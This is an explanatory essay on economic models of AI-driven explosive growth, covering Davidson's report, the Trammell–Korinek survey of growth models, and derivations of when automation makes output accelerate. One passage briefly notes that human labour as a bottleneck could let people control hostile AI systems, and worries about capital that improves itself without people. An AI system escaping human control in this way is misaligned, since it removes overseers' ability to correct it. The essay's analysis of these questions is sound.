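A Type II explosion can occur when progress speeds up as the economy or its technology advances. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains how Aghion and colleagues reduced Good's argument to a simple case of this, in which a machine improves at a rate that depends on its current capability. Returns to scale play the same role as φ in the research equation when the number of researchers is fixed. With increasing returns, the machine's capability becomes infinite in finite time.

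Suppose, for example, that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size and starts at 2% a year. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on. These times add up to 50 years, so under this equation, infinitely many doublings occur before year 50. Nothing limits them because the equation leaves out energy supply, land and the minimum time needed to build a factory. Year 50 would be a forecast only if the equation held for an economy of any size, which is impossible for a real economy.

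A curve of this general kind fits estimates of gross world product back to 10,000 BCE, and if extended it reaches infinity in 2047. One response is to reject any model with this result. Davidson connects this objection to a 1994 remark by Robert Solow, who was willing to hear that a quantity would eventually pass every limit, but not that "it will exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

Davidson replies that models hold only within limits. Newtonian mechanics fails for objects moving near the speed of light, but engineers still use it for slower ones. We should also expect the growth model to fail eventually, because once people use the available physical resources in the best possible way, investing more can't raise output much further. But the existence of this ceiling is only weak evidence that the economy has already reached it. He adds that some models, including Nordhaus's, predict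 very fast growth that never reaches infinity.

The numerical example supports him. Growth passes 30% a year in about year 47, when the economy is only 15 times its original size. That increase is large but not absurd, since US income per person has grown about as much since 1870. An equation could therefore be roughly right about year 47 even if it is badly wrong about year 50.

The models could also fail much earlier. Davidson's argument removes a reason for dismissing them, but it doesn't show that they hold up to 30% growth. Regulation or shortages of materials might stop the acceleration at 8%. Whether they would depends on the economy, not on whether growth can become infinite.

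### Why Open Philanthropy wanted an answer

Open Philanthropy funded work on risks from advanced AI alongside other causes, and the priority this work deserved depended partly on how soon AI might transform society. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had drafted a forecast for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that makes GWP grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. In the draft, she estimated a probability of about 50% that it would arrive by 2050 and about 80% that it would arrive by 2100.

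Because Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, economists could in principle refute her forecast without knowing anything about computers. If they had strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, transformative AI in her sense could not arrive this century. Davidson investigated whether economists had such reasons and concluded that they did not. His conclusion defends Cotra's estimates against one objection, but it doesn't show that her dates are right.

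Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, so his argument didn't require infinite output. His blog post for general readers, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), described what such growth would be like. The world economy would double every two to three years, instead of every 20 to 30. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. The change from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to about 3.5 billion smartphone users by 2021 would have taken about four years. Both examples include the time people need to adopt an invention, so faster discovery alone would not produce change this fast.

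The 30% threshold is arbitrary, and Nordhaus had already used 20%. Any finite threshold makes the claim easier to assess than a singularity, because growth doesn't have to accelerate for ever. It could jump to 35% and stay there, or pass 30% for a decade and then fall back. But a threshold can also exclude important changes. An economy growing by 15% a year would double about every five years, a huge break with the past, yet it would not count as explosive.

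### What kind of AI would be enough?

With a finite threshold, the question becomes which tasks capital can perform without people, in production or research, and how fast that set grows. Davidson drew three possible answers from a range of growth models about what AI would be sufficient for explosive growth. None of them accounts for obstacles that the models omit, such as regulation.

One way AI could cause explosive growth, in Cobb–Douglas models, is by pushing capital's share of income past a tipping point. Growth is steady below that point, but above it growth accelerates and becomes explosive within a few decades. Capital's share is set by its exponent, which building more machines doesn't change. Automation can change it, because when machines take over a task, that task's weight moves from labour's exponent to capital's. In one of Davidson's models, capital's share would have to rise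 from about 40% to above 75% in both production and research.

He put only limited weight on this answer because the tipping points disappear in more general models that let σ differ from 1, so they may be a product of the special case σ = 1. He did not dismiss the answer, because the Cobb–Douglas function describes the last hundred years of growth fairly well.

Davidson gave more weight to the view that AI must raise σ above 1, as in Nordhaus's model. He considered explosive growth plausible if σ rose above 1 in either production or research, and likely if it did so in both. But this answer uses a single number for how well machines replace people across a whole sector. That average may be wrong for individual jobs if, for example, a machine is an excellent substitute for a bookkeeper but a useless one for a nurse.

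He put the most weight on AI that automates tasks very quickly, either by doing them itself or by finding ways for other machines to do them. He relied on the task-based model of Aghion and colleagues, in which automating a single batch of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and a lasting increase requires automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. If that fraction is large enough, growth could reach 30%, with full automation as the extreme case.

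This order seems right, because employers automate particular tasks, and an economy-wide σ or capital share largely summarises how much they have automated. The pace of automation also matters, since automating the same tasks over ten years would affect growth very differently from automating them over two hundred.

On all three answers, explosive growth could begin before machines are perfect substitutes for people, but the condition is still demanding. Davidson judged overall that AI would have to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and deploying new technologies. In the blog post he described this as AI that can replace people in most jobs, including doing cutting-edge science, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories.

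Economists can already collect evidence on the reformulated question. They can estimate σ, follow capital's share of income and record which tasks firms have handed to machines, but no comparable observation could show that output was on its way to infinity. People who disagree about growth can also use the new question to say where they disagree. Someone may accept that AI will soon write most software and still expect slow growth, because software is a small part of what an economy needs.

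But the models omit much of what happens when machines take over work. The task-based model assumes that workers who lose one task move smoothly to another. If retraining takes years, growth will be slower than the model predicts. The model also handles new kinds of work badly, since adding a task to it can only lower output, whereas people usually take up new tasks because they are worth doing. The model could also underestimate growth, because firms can often reorganise their work to avoid a task that no machine can do.

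The task-based model's largest omission is how automation comes about. It takes the pace of automation as given, much as Solow's model does with technology. But finding out how to automate a task is a kind of research. If AI can do part of that research, automating some tasks makes it quicker to automate the rest, and growth could accelerate sooner than it would at a fixed pace of automation. If the remaining tasks are much harder to automate than the early ones, though, automation could slow down long before machines can do most jobs.

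## What did the 2020 survey of growth models find?

In October 2020, eight months before Davidson's report, Trammell and Korinek released a working paper that collected the models in which AI could change long-run growth and compared their implications for output, wages and the labour share. They subtitled it "A guide to the vast range of possibilities" and gave no dates or probabilities. The text now in circulation dates from February 2023.

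In the surveyed models, growth could fall, rise to a permanently higher rate, keep rising, or reach infinity in finite time. Wages could fall to zero or grow faster than output. Trammell and Korinek use infinite output only as a benchmark, not as a literal prediction. They also assume that all workers are alike and employed, and they consider only the long run, so a collapse in wages in a model may correspond to mass unemployment in reality.

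The survey sorts the models by whether machines replace people in making goods, making new ideas, or both. It starts with AI that only makes machines more productive, with σ still below 1. As in Nordhaus's model, this doesn't raise long-run growth, and labour's share of income approaches 100%. That is the opposite of what people usually expect from AI, and of the recent trend in the most automated industries. To get a different result, a model has to change how machines and people combine.

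### Machines that make goods

A 2001 model by Robin Hanson illustrates the first group well. In the simplified form that Trammell and Korinek use, output depends on equipment, labour and land:

Y = Q^a · L^b · W^(1−a−b)

Q is equipment, L is labour and W is land, which is fixed. A unit of capital can serve either as equipment or as a robot that does exactly what a person does. Technology makes all capital more productive, at a growth rate g_A. Robots are possible from the start but cost too much, so owners at first use all their capital as equipment. As equipment accumulates, wages rise and capital gets cheaper, until a robot is worth building. Robots are perfect substitutes for people throughout the model, and only their relative price changes.

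Before that point, output grows at a/(1−a) times g_A. Afterwards it grows at (a+b)/(1−a−b) times g_A. If a is 0.3, b is 0.6, land's exponent is 0.1 and technology improves by 2% a year, growth jumps from about 0.9% to 18% a year. Capital now does both jobs, so a fixed workforce no longer slows growth, and only land still does. In Hanson's own, slightly more realistic version, where capital's productivity doubles every two years, growth goes from 4.3% to 45% a year.

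Human and robot labour together still account for 60% of income, but the human share shrinks towards zero. Wages also fall, by 2% a year in this example, because the effective supply of labour (people plus ever better robots) grows 2% a year faster than output.

The wage result depends on the model's assumptions, though. If technology improves equipment but not robots, growth still rises, to 6% a year, and wages merely level off. If instead land is hard to replace (σ below 1 between land and everything else), as in a model by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, growth eventually stops, landowners receive nearly all income and wages fall to zero. All three versions assume that robots can perfectly substitute for people.

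Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray modelled an economy in which robots can perfectly replace people in making goods, but building robots also takes capital and labour. If only people can supply that labour, robots raise the limit on output without producing lasting growth, and people keep a positive share of income. If a robot with plenty of capital can build more than one robot, the economy grows indefinitely without new technology, people's share of income falls to zero and wages settle at a lower level.

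In the task-based model of Aghion and colleagues, suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and each year machines become able to do 2% of the tasks that still need people. Machines are plentiful, so human work is what limits output. Automation eases that limit by concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks, which has the same effect as making them more productive. With a constant workforce, output and wages both grow by 4% a year.

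In this example, the labour share settles at 80% of income, even though machines do nearly all the tasks. This assumes that people save 20% of output, that capital doesn't wear out, and that capital doing every task alone would produce one unit of output per unit of capital a year. It also assumes that automation is never quite complete. If machines could do every task, growth would rise to 20% a year, wages would drop to the cost of having a machine do the same work, and the labour share would fall towards zero.

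People also invent new tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled an economy in which new tasks that only people can do keep replacing old ones. The labour share is stable if task creation keeps pace with automation. There is some reason to expect this, because firms gain little from automating more tasks than they have the capital to perform. But automation can outpace task creation if it becomes much easier to invent than new tasks, and AI might well make it so.

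In a model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, better robots make everyone poorer in the long run. They assumed that young people work and save half their wages, while retired people spend everything they own. In the survey's version, making robots 21% more productive cuts wages by about 9%. Retired people gain for one period, but the young then invest less, and output ends up lower than before. Trammell and Korinek point out that in practice people who live off capital save more than wage earners do, so the same mechanism would probably raise growth. A government could also prevent the loss by transferring money from the old to the young.

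### Machines that make ideas

In the second group, AI speeds up research while people still make the goods. A 2019 model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. A researcher who can draw on 10 ideas has 1,024 possible combinations, and one with 20 has about a million. Few are any use, and finding those few is the hard part. The number of discoveries is proportional to

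((2^n)^q − 1) / q

Here n is the number of ideas within reach and q measures how well researchers search. As q approaches zero, discoveries become proportional to n, and the formula gives about 7, 14, 28 and 55 discoveries for n = 10, 20, 40 and 80. With q at 0.1, the same values of n give 10, 30, 150 and 2,550.

When q is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary research equation with φ between 0 and 1. If AI permanently raised q above zero, output would become infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek infer that q must be zero at present, if the model is roughly right. But it is suspicious that any positive q would make output infinite. They also note that the model needs a positive φ, whereas Bloom and colleagues estimated it at −2.1.

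AI could also slow research down. If it makes inventions easy to copy, the monopoly profits that reward innovation shrink and technology may stall.

Wages are hard to define in this group of models, because researchers can't all be paid as much as their work adds to output. But wages should rise with output if people make all the goods and become more productive as technology improves.

### Machines that do both

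The third group had received the least study and gives the most extreme results. If σ is above 1 in goods production, and capital can do at least a Cobb–Douglas share of research, output becomes infinite in finite time whatever the value of φ, unless natural resources limit growth.

Growth can still accelerate as research gets harder, because the number of machines doing the research also grows. With φ at −2.1 and λ at 1, a stock of research machines growing by 20% a year raises technology by about 6.5% a year. Better technology then makes the stock of machines grow faster, so technology grows faster the next year.

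The table gives a selection of the outcomes in Trammell and Korinek.

| What AI does | Growth | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves machines, σ below 1 | Unchanged | Rises to 100% | Somewhat higher |
| Raises σ above 1, machines keep improving | Rises without limit | Falls to 0 | Growth rises without limit |
| Makes machines perfect substitutes, machines keep improving | Rises without limit | Falls to 0 | Low and constant |
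| The same, with a constant income share for land | Permanently higher | Falls to 0 | Fall to 0 |
| Makes machines perfect substitutes, land hard to replace | Unchanged | Falls to 0 | Fall to 0 |
| Replaces people in making goods but not robots | Unchanged, at higher output | Positive | Constant |
| Automates more tasks each year but never all | Permanently higher | Positive | Grow faster |
| Lowers wages and so saving | Unchanged, at lower output | Falls to 0 | Fall to 0 |
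| Permanently improves the search for ideas | Infinite output in finite time | Undefined | Undefined |
| Weakens the reward for innovation | Lower | Undefined | Undefined |
| Replaces people in goods and research | Infinite output in finite time | Undefined | Undefined |

The share of rows with a given outcome is not the probability of that outcome, because the table covers only the models that economists had written by then, and they had reasons for writing some and not others. Trammell and Korinek argue that most economists consider only cases with constant long-run growth, out of habit. Even Aghion and colleagues, who took fast growth seriously, called σ below 1 in research the natural case partly because a higher σ would lead to explosive growth. This amounts to choosing an assumption for its conclusion, which may be sensible for explaining the 20th century but is not evidence against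 explosive growth in the future.

Apart from its effect on income, the labour share also matters for human control over AI. If people remain a bottleneck, they could in principle control hostile AI systems by going on strike. Trammell and Korinek, who make this observation, are more worried by models in which capital can grow and improve itself without people.

### Why wages can rise while labour's share vanishes

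The average wage equals the labour share times output, divided by the number of workers. If the labour share halves while output per worker triples, wages rise by half. So workers could be either rich or destitute when the labour share is near zero.

The standard formula from earlier can illustrate this with numbers. The economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, and capital has a weight of 0.4, so workers receive 60% of income. Capital then grows while the workforce and its skills stay the same. In two of the four cases below, land earns a constant 5% of income. The initial wage is 1 in each case.

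| Economy | Wage at K = 100 | Wage at K = 10,000 | Labour share at K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2, no land | 4.6 | 41 | 1.5% |
| σ = 2, with land | 3.9 | 28 | 1.4% |
| Perfect substitutes, no land | 1 | 1 | 0.015% |
| Perfect substitutes, with land | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.014% |

Labour's share nearly disappears in all four economies, yet the wage ranges from 41 times its starting level to a third below it.

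Trammell and Korinek, in their September 2025 revision, compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If newcomers have the same skills as the locals, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everybody. If their skills differ, the two groups gain from trading, and the locals' total pay goes up, though workers in some occupations may lose. The σ = 2 economy works like the second case, because people are slightly different from machines and the difference becomes more valuable as machines become abundant.

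This reasoning relies on constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling capital and labour doubles output. When they are the only inputs, more capital can't reduce the average wage. If production also needs land, which is in fixed supply, people and machines together have diminishing returns. This tends to lower wages, though imperfect substitution between people and machines tends to raise them.

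If technology improves only machines, wages rise as long as the share of income that doesn't go to natural resources exceeds (σ−1)/σ, where σ measures how easily machines can substitute for people. If natural resources receive 5% of income, wages rise for any σ below 20. Resource scarcity alone would therefore lower wages only if machines were extremely close substitutes for people.

The third influence on wages is the direction of technical change. If some progress makes workers themselves more productive, wages can rise even when machines are perfect substitutes and there is no land. But technology can also draw equipment away from workers. Trammell and Korinek give the example of an economy with two sectors, one run entirely by robots and one in which people use equipment. When robots improve, investors move capital into the robot sector until it earns the same return in both, which leaves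 each worker with less equipment.

With an equipment exponent of one third, doubling the efficiency of robots cuts equipment per worker by about 65% and wages by 29%. To prevent this, technology that helps workers would have to improve at least half as fast as robots. The economy as a whole is richer, and owners of capital could compensate workers, but nothing in the model makes them do so.

In a 2024 paper, Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied how wages change during the transition to full automation. They fitted a task-based model to economic data and let the automated share of tasks reach 100% in a finite time. In the model, wages rise, then fall, and finally stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust, because automating a few more tasks today acts like an improvement in workers' productivity, but they are much less sure about the fall.

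They doubt that past data can reveal what wages would be after full automation. Workers might have been productive because they do each task well, or because the tasks they do carry a lot of weight in output. As long as σ stays below 1, different mixtures of the two fit the same history of output and wages but imply different wages after full automation. At σ = 0.5, for example, doubling the assumed weight and adjusting workers' productivity to fit the same history gives a final wage four times as high. In the model, the process that raised wages for centuries could eventually lower them, but we can't use it to predict how low they would go.

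People may also want a person to provide some services, however good the machines are. Korinek suggests that these might include childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and oversight of AI. Horses and sailboats are a loose precedent, since people still spend a good deal of money on both even though engines took over most of their work. Trammell and Korinek conclude that economic theory can't predict the price of such old-fashioned services. That seems right, although the job market might be small if it consisted only of things people buy for sentimental reasons.

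### From "vast range" to "robustly"

Trammell and Korinek published a second version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in October 2023. They reorganised it around two regularities that Nicholas Kaldor had described in 1957, steady growth in output per person and a stable labour share. Large language models had improved a great deal by then, and the new abstract was bolder, concluding that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed up growth and lower the labour share. They had changed their view of what the models implied as a whole, although the table of outcomes was almost the same, row for row.

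Trammell and Korinek rewrote the survey more thoroughly in September 2025, and it appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. According to their current abstract, fully automating production would "robustly" raise growth dramatically and lower the labour share, while automating research alone may not. Wages could rise or fall.

Much of Trammell and Korinek's new confidence comes from asking a narrower question. They now define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. This definition excludes several of the original scenarios in which growth didn't change, such as AI that only improves existing machines. "Robustly" therefore means that fast growth follows in nearly every model if machines can do the work, not that machines will be able to do it.

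In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek also make a new argument about natural resources. As in the earlier versions, a scarce resource that is hard to replace could stop growth altogether, but they think such a limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and this share isn't noticeably rising. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth.

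The survey concentrates on the case in which resources keep a constant 5% share of income. Full automation then raises capital's share from about 33% to 95%. With a constant population, long-run output growth rises from 1.5 times the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) to 20 times. If TFP grows by 1% a year, output growth rises from 1.5% to 20% a year, which is still below Davidson's 30% unless technological progress also speeds up.

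The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge in a footnote that resources are hard to replace over short periods, and that their share may have stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use them more efficiently. If growth accelerated suddenly, those improvements might not keep up. They still expect a substantial period of faster growth before any resource limit takes hold.

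It also now seems less likely that AI will reduce saving. As machines become more productive, the return on investment rises, which gives people who plan ahead a growing incentive to save. Trammell and Korinek show that saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people become ever less willing to postpone spending as they get richer. The argument applies better to long-lived investors than to the retired people in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, who spend everything before they die.

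Another argument, already in Hanson's model, plays a larger part in 2025. If a robot that can do all human work is possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying, even if its price never falls. With a capital exponent of one third, firms start building these robots once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that replaces one person. This could take a long time. If the robot costs 100 times today's capital per worker, and capital per worker grows by 2% a year, the wait is about 200 years. For forecasts about this century, how quickly robots get cheaper and more capable matters far more.

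Trammell and Korinek changed their view of automated research for a different reason. In the first version, they agreed with a paper by Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern that AI able to do research would have more radical effects than robots that replace only manual and other non-research work. They also derived the condition for automated research to sustain growth while people still make the goods: λ/(1−φ) must be at least 1. They cited Bloom and colleagues' estimate of φ elsewhere in the paper but didn't put it into this condition.

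In 2025, Trammell and Korinek applied an estimate already available in 2020 to their 2020 equation. This gives a ratio of about one third, well short of 1, so research automation alone would not sustain even steady growth without a growing population. They still think that automating research might have more explosive effects than automating production, if AI research has better returns than human research, but they consider this route less certain. They add that automated researchers could speed the arrival of machines that do everything else.

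## What do the equations predict if AI can replace workers?

In Davidson's thought experiment, Google announces tomorrow that it has built robots that can do anything a human worker can, at a lower cost. He called the scenario extreme and chose it because it is easy to put into a growth model. It doesn't address whether anyone can build such robots, which can't be determined from growth theory.

In the scenario, the labour supply consists of people and robots:

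L = H + R, with Ṙ = sY − δR

H is the number of human workers, R is the number of robots, s is the share of output invested in robots, and δ, which now stands for depreciation, is the fraction of robots that wears out each year. The second equation is the usual one for capital, so labour can accumulate again, as it did before the demographic transition. More ideas raise output, which pays for more robots, which produce more ideas.

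Growth accelerated the last time labour could be accumulated, so Davidson argues that we should by default expect it to accelerate again. Models of modern growth, which treat robots as a kind of capital, lead to the same conclusion without relying on the disputed record of early growth.

In those models, ordinary capital has diminishing returns because people have to operate it. In Davidson's example, AI replaces both the laptop and its user, which removes this limit. Growth then accelerates if the extra capital increases research faster than research gets harder.

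### When does growth speed up?

Aghion and colleagues wrote down a model in which capital does part of the work in research as well as in production. Davidson added land to make it more cautious:

Y = A^η · K^α · L_Y^γ · W^(1−α−γ)

Ȧ = A^φ · K^β · L_A^λ · W^(1−β−λ)

K̇ = sY − δK

L_Y is the number of people who make goods, L_A is the number who do research, and W is land or any other natural resource that people can't increase. Capital has the exponent α in production and β in research. The exponent η (eta) measures how strongly technology raises output, and setting it to 1 only fixes the units for measuring technology. Automation raises α and β and lowers labour's exponents.

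To find out when growth accelerates, hold the numbers of workers and researchers constant. (Steady population growth would not change the condition.) In the long run, capital and output grow at the same rate, because people invest a constant share of output. Output is proportional to A^η · K^α, so capital keeps pace with it only if

K ∝ A^(η/(1−α))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Put this into the research equation and divide by A to get technology's growth rate:

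g ∝ A^(ηβ/(1−α) − (1−φ))

As technology improves, its growth rate rises if the exponent is positive, that is, if

ηβ/(1−α) > 1−φ

The left side is the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by 1%, because better technology lets the economy build more capital. The right side is the percentage by which research effort has to rise after that improvement to keep technology growing at the same rate.

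Davidson rounds Bloom and colleagues' estimate of φ to −2 and sets both α and β to 0.4, capital's recent share of income. If technology improves by 1%, capital rises by about 1.67% and research effort by 0.67%. Research effort would have to rise by 3% to keep growth steady, so growth slows unless the number of researchers increases. If capital has the same exponent a in both equations, growth accelerates once a exceeds 0.75, because a/(1−a) is then greater than 3.

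Davidson thought capital's share of income was unlikely to pass 75% within a couple of decades but could do so by 2100. The share had risen by about 5% in the previous 20 years. Even if that means five percentage points, rising another 35 points at the same pace would take 140 years, so automation would have to speed up considerably for the share to pass 75% by 2100.

The threshold also depends heavily on φ. Aghion and colleagues illustrated their condition with φ at 0.5. With η at 1, growth would then accelerate once capital's exponents passed one third, which is roughly their current value. Since growth isn't accelerating, 0.5 looks too high for today's economy.

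Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar threshold, 0.68, in a model with full automation but diminishing returns in production. The condition is slightly easier to meet in their model because research uses a share of output, which rises with technology as well as with capital.

The derivation above assumes that capital keeps up with technology. But when growth accelerates, capital lags, because people have to produce and save before they can invest. A more careful version compares the two growth rates. Ignoring depreciation, capital's growth speeds up when ηg_A > (1−α)g_K, and technology's growth speeds up when βg_K > (1−φ)g_A. If α and β are both 0.4, capital's growth speeds up only if technology grows more than 0.6 times as fast as capital, and technology's growth speeds up only if that ratio is below 0.13, so both can't speed up at once. If α and β are both 0.8, both speed up when the ratio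 is between 0.2 and 0.27.

It takes more work to prove that the economy ends up in this range and that output then becomes infinite in finite time. The last step of the proof by Aghion and colleagues was wrong. Charles Jones has since noted this in the margin of the paper, crediting Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof. Another note links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro that Jones calls elegant. Trammell also corrected the proof in Davidson's report, and the condition itself still holds.

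### Four cases

A Cobb–Douglas model holds the elasticity of substitution, σ, at exactly 1. To let σ vary, Davidson replaced the separate capital and labour terms with the constant-elasticity formula, written here as F:

Y = A^η · F_Y(K, L)^α · W^(1−α)

Ȧ = A^φ · F_A(K, L)^β · W^(1−β)

In this model, the exponents α and β measure the effect of increasing capital and labour together while land stays fixed. Values close to 1 are realistic, whereas 0.4 was realistic in the previous model, where the exponents applied to capital alone. Land's exponent in production is 1−α.

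When capital is abundant, F depends only on labour if σ is below 1, because scarce labour is the bottleneck, and is roughly proportional to capital if σ is above 1. Production and research can each have σ above or below 1, which gives four cases. The last column of the table uses η = 1, φ = −2, and α = β = 0.9.

| σ in production | σ in research | Growth accelerates if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
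| Below 1 | Below 1 | φ > 1 | No |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | α ≥ 1, or φ > 1 | No (yes without land) |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | ηβ > 1−φ | No: 0.9 against 3 |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | ηβ/(1−α) > 1−φ | Yes: 9 against 3 |

Davidson writes "α + β = 0.9" for the last case, but he must mean α = β = 0.9, because his figure of 9 is 0.9 divided by 0.1. If the exponents added to 0.9, at 0.45 each, the left side would be 0.82 and growth would not accelerate.

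When σ is below 1 in both production and research, the economy behaves much as it does now. Machines help people but can't make up for a shortage of them, and the number of researchers determines long-run growth.

If machines can replace people in production but not in research, the result depends on whether production requires land. If it doesn't, α is 1 and output is proportional to capital, so growth keeps rising as long as people discover anything at all, as in Nordhaus's model. If it does, capital still has diminishing returns, so growth may be higher than before but doesn't keep rising.

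If machines can replace people only in research, the number of workers still limits the production of goods, including new research machines. A 1% improvement in technology raises output, and eventually the stock of machines, by 1%. With β at 0.9, research effort then rises by 0.9%, but it would have to rise by 3%. This is the long-run reason Trammell and Korinek later had more confidence in automated production than in automated research. Aghion and colleagues derived infinite output from automating research alone, but only for φ above 0.

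When machines can replace people in both production and research, a 1% improvement in technology leads in the long run to 10% more capital and 9% more research, three times the research needed for growth to accelerate. Land could prevent this acceleration, but if its exponent is the same in both equations, that exponent would have to be at least 0.25, more than five times natural resources' current share of income.

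### Full automation step by step

The mathematics is simplest if machines do everything, land doesn't matter and nothing wears out. Then

Y = AK, K̇ = sAK and Ȧ = A^φ · K

Davidson covers this case with his general condition, in which the left side becomes infinite when α is 1. A direct derivation, which is not in his report, also shows how fast growth accelerates. Dividing the research equation by the capital equation removes time:

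dA/dK = A^(φ−1) / s

Rearranging this to A^(1−φ) dA = dK/s and integrating both sides gives

K = s · A^(2−φ) / (2−φ) + C

where C is a constant that depends on the starting values. Now put this expression for K back into the research equation:

Ȧ = s · A² / (2−φ) + C · A^φ

For any φ below 2, A² eventually becomes much larger than A^φ, so Ȧ approaches sA²/(2−φ). Technology's growth rate is then proportional to its level, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Technology and output both become infinite in (2−φ)/(sA) years, a time that is longer for lower φ but always finite.

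Suppose people invest 25% of output, a year's output is one third of the capital stock, and φ is −2. Capital initially grows by 8.3% a year and output by about 10%. Output growth passes 30% a year after 31 years, and the equations predict infinite output after 48 years. If φ were −10 instead, that would take 144 years.

Land can make the acceleration much slower. The table repeats the calculation for different values of capital's exponent. Machines still start at the same growth rate and don't wear out. The other figures also come from this exercise, not from Davidson.

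| Capital's exponent in both equations | Rise in growth rate each time technology doubles | Years until output growth passes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | None | Never |
| 0.8 | 15% | 170 |
| 0.9 | 52% | 54 |
| 1 | 100% | 31 |

An exponent of 0.8 meets the condition for acceleration, but growth accelerates too slowly to become explosive before 2100. Davidson expected explosive growth within a few decades of passing the tipping point, but on these numbers that happens only if the economy passes it by a wide margin.

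### What substitution alone does not give

Machines also wear out. If they do all the work and technology stops improving, output is AK with a constant A, and the growth rate is

g = sA − δ

If an economy saves 25% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to depreciation each year and has annual output equal to one third of its capital stock, it grows by about 3.3% a year. An economy in which robots do every job could therefore grow only about as fast as the world economy does now. To grow by 30% a year with the same saving and depreciation rates, it would have to produce 1.4 times its capital stock every year, more than four times as much per unit of capital as in the example. These figures are calculated from Davidson's formula, but he says only that growth at a constant A "could be very fast".

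Davidson points out that growth keeps accelerating only if technology makes machines more productive. If progress improved only human workers, it would no longer affect growth once machines had replaced them, and growth would stay at sA − δ. This condition deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the standard account of the past is that technology has mainly made workers more productive. A robot that does a worker's job would presumably benefit from many of the same improvements, such as a better factory layout, but the models assume this rather than show it.

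Predictions about full automation differ even among models in which technology comes from experience. In Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, productivity rises with total investment, so a growing stock of robots keeps raising it and growth accelerates. But in Frankel's model, productivity depends on capital per worker. If robots count as workers, investors build robots and equipment together, so capital per worker stops rising and productivity stops rising with it. Davidson lists Frankel's model as one that doesn't predict explosive growth, but he thinks such models have serious problems, including the knife-edge conditions they need to explain steady growth.

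Depreciation also delays the acceleration when technology does improve. In the full-automation example, suppose that 5% of capital wears out each year and technology at first grows by 1.1% a year. In a simulation of the equations, growth starts at 4.4% and takes about 60 years to reach 30%, roughly twice as long as without depreciation.

If people still did all the research, explosive growth would take far longer to arrive. Output per unit of capital has to rise 4.2-fold, and with φ at −2 the total research needed rises with the cube of the level of technology, so the world would need about 74 times as much research as it has done so far. This would take over a century if the number of researchers grew by 4% a year. Replacing people in production alone is therefore enough for growth to accelerate in the model without land, but it might not bring explosive growth before 2100.

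### The price of a machine worker

All these waits depend on assuming that an automated economy would initially have annual output equal to one third of its capital stock, which is roughly the ratio in an economy where people do most of the work. If machine workers were cheap, the same investment would yield much more output, and growth could be very fast even without further technological progress.

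Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap they would have to be. In their model, AI workers take the place of human ones, labour has an exponent of 0.7 and other capital 0.3, and technology is constant. Investors divide their money between AI workers and other capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of building an AI system that does as much work as one person. At a saving rate of 20%, that comes to about $15,000.

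They then estimated what such a system might cost. The human brain performs very roughly 10^15 computing operations per second, and machine-learning hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000 per worker when they wrote. Explosive growth would therefore need a saving rate of about 20%, which is normal in Western countries and well below what several East Asian economies have reached. Adding delays of a few years between investing and having a working AI system lowered growth only slightly.

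The price of an AI worker matters so much because the workforce is large. At $15,000 each, AI workers equal in number to the 165 million people in the US labour force would cost about $2.5 trillion, a small addition to a capital stock of $70 trillion. At $500,000 each, they would cost $82 trillion, more than all the capital in the country. Depending on the price, it could take years or decades for machines to outweigh human labour and for output to become roughly proportional to capital. Davidson allowed for a few decades but expected it to take only years.

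The $15,000 estimate seems optimistic for the whole economy. It assumes software as efficient as the brain, and it covers computing but not the bodies robots would need for physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume depreciation is far below 30% a year. In their model, about 70% of investment goes into AI workers. If AI workers lasted five years, losing about 20% of their value annually, and other capital lost 5%, average depreciation would be 15.5%. An economy that only just met their condition would then grow by about 15% a year, half the stated rate. That would still be extraordinary, and cheaper hardware could make up the difference.

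In these equations, replacing workers leads to 30% growth only if machine workers are cheap from the start or technology keeps making capital more productive. Automated research could help with both, since making AI workers cheaper is a research problem.

### If technology improves at a given pace

A more cautious kind of model leaves research out. As in the simplified version of Robin Hanson's robot model, technology improves machines at a constant rate, g_A, and land limits production. Full automation then raises growth to a higher constant rate. If w is land's exponent, that rate is

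g = (1−w)g_A / w

If land's exponent is 0.1, output grows nine times as fast as capital's productivity, so 30% annual growth in output requires capital's productivity to grow by 3.3% a year. If the exponent is 0.2, output grows only four times as fast, and the required rate rises to 7.5%.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* contains the best-known result of this kind, a jump in growth from 4.3% to 45% a year. Hanson separated computers from other capital because computer prices had long been falling much faster.

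His growth formula can be written as

g = (g_A + an + cp) / (1 − b − c)

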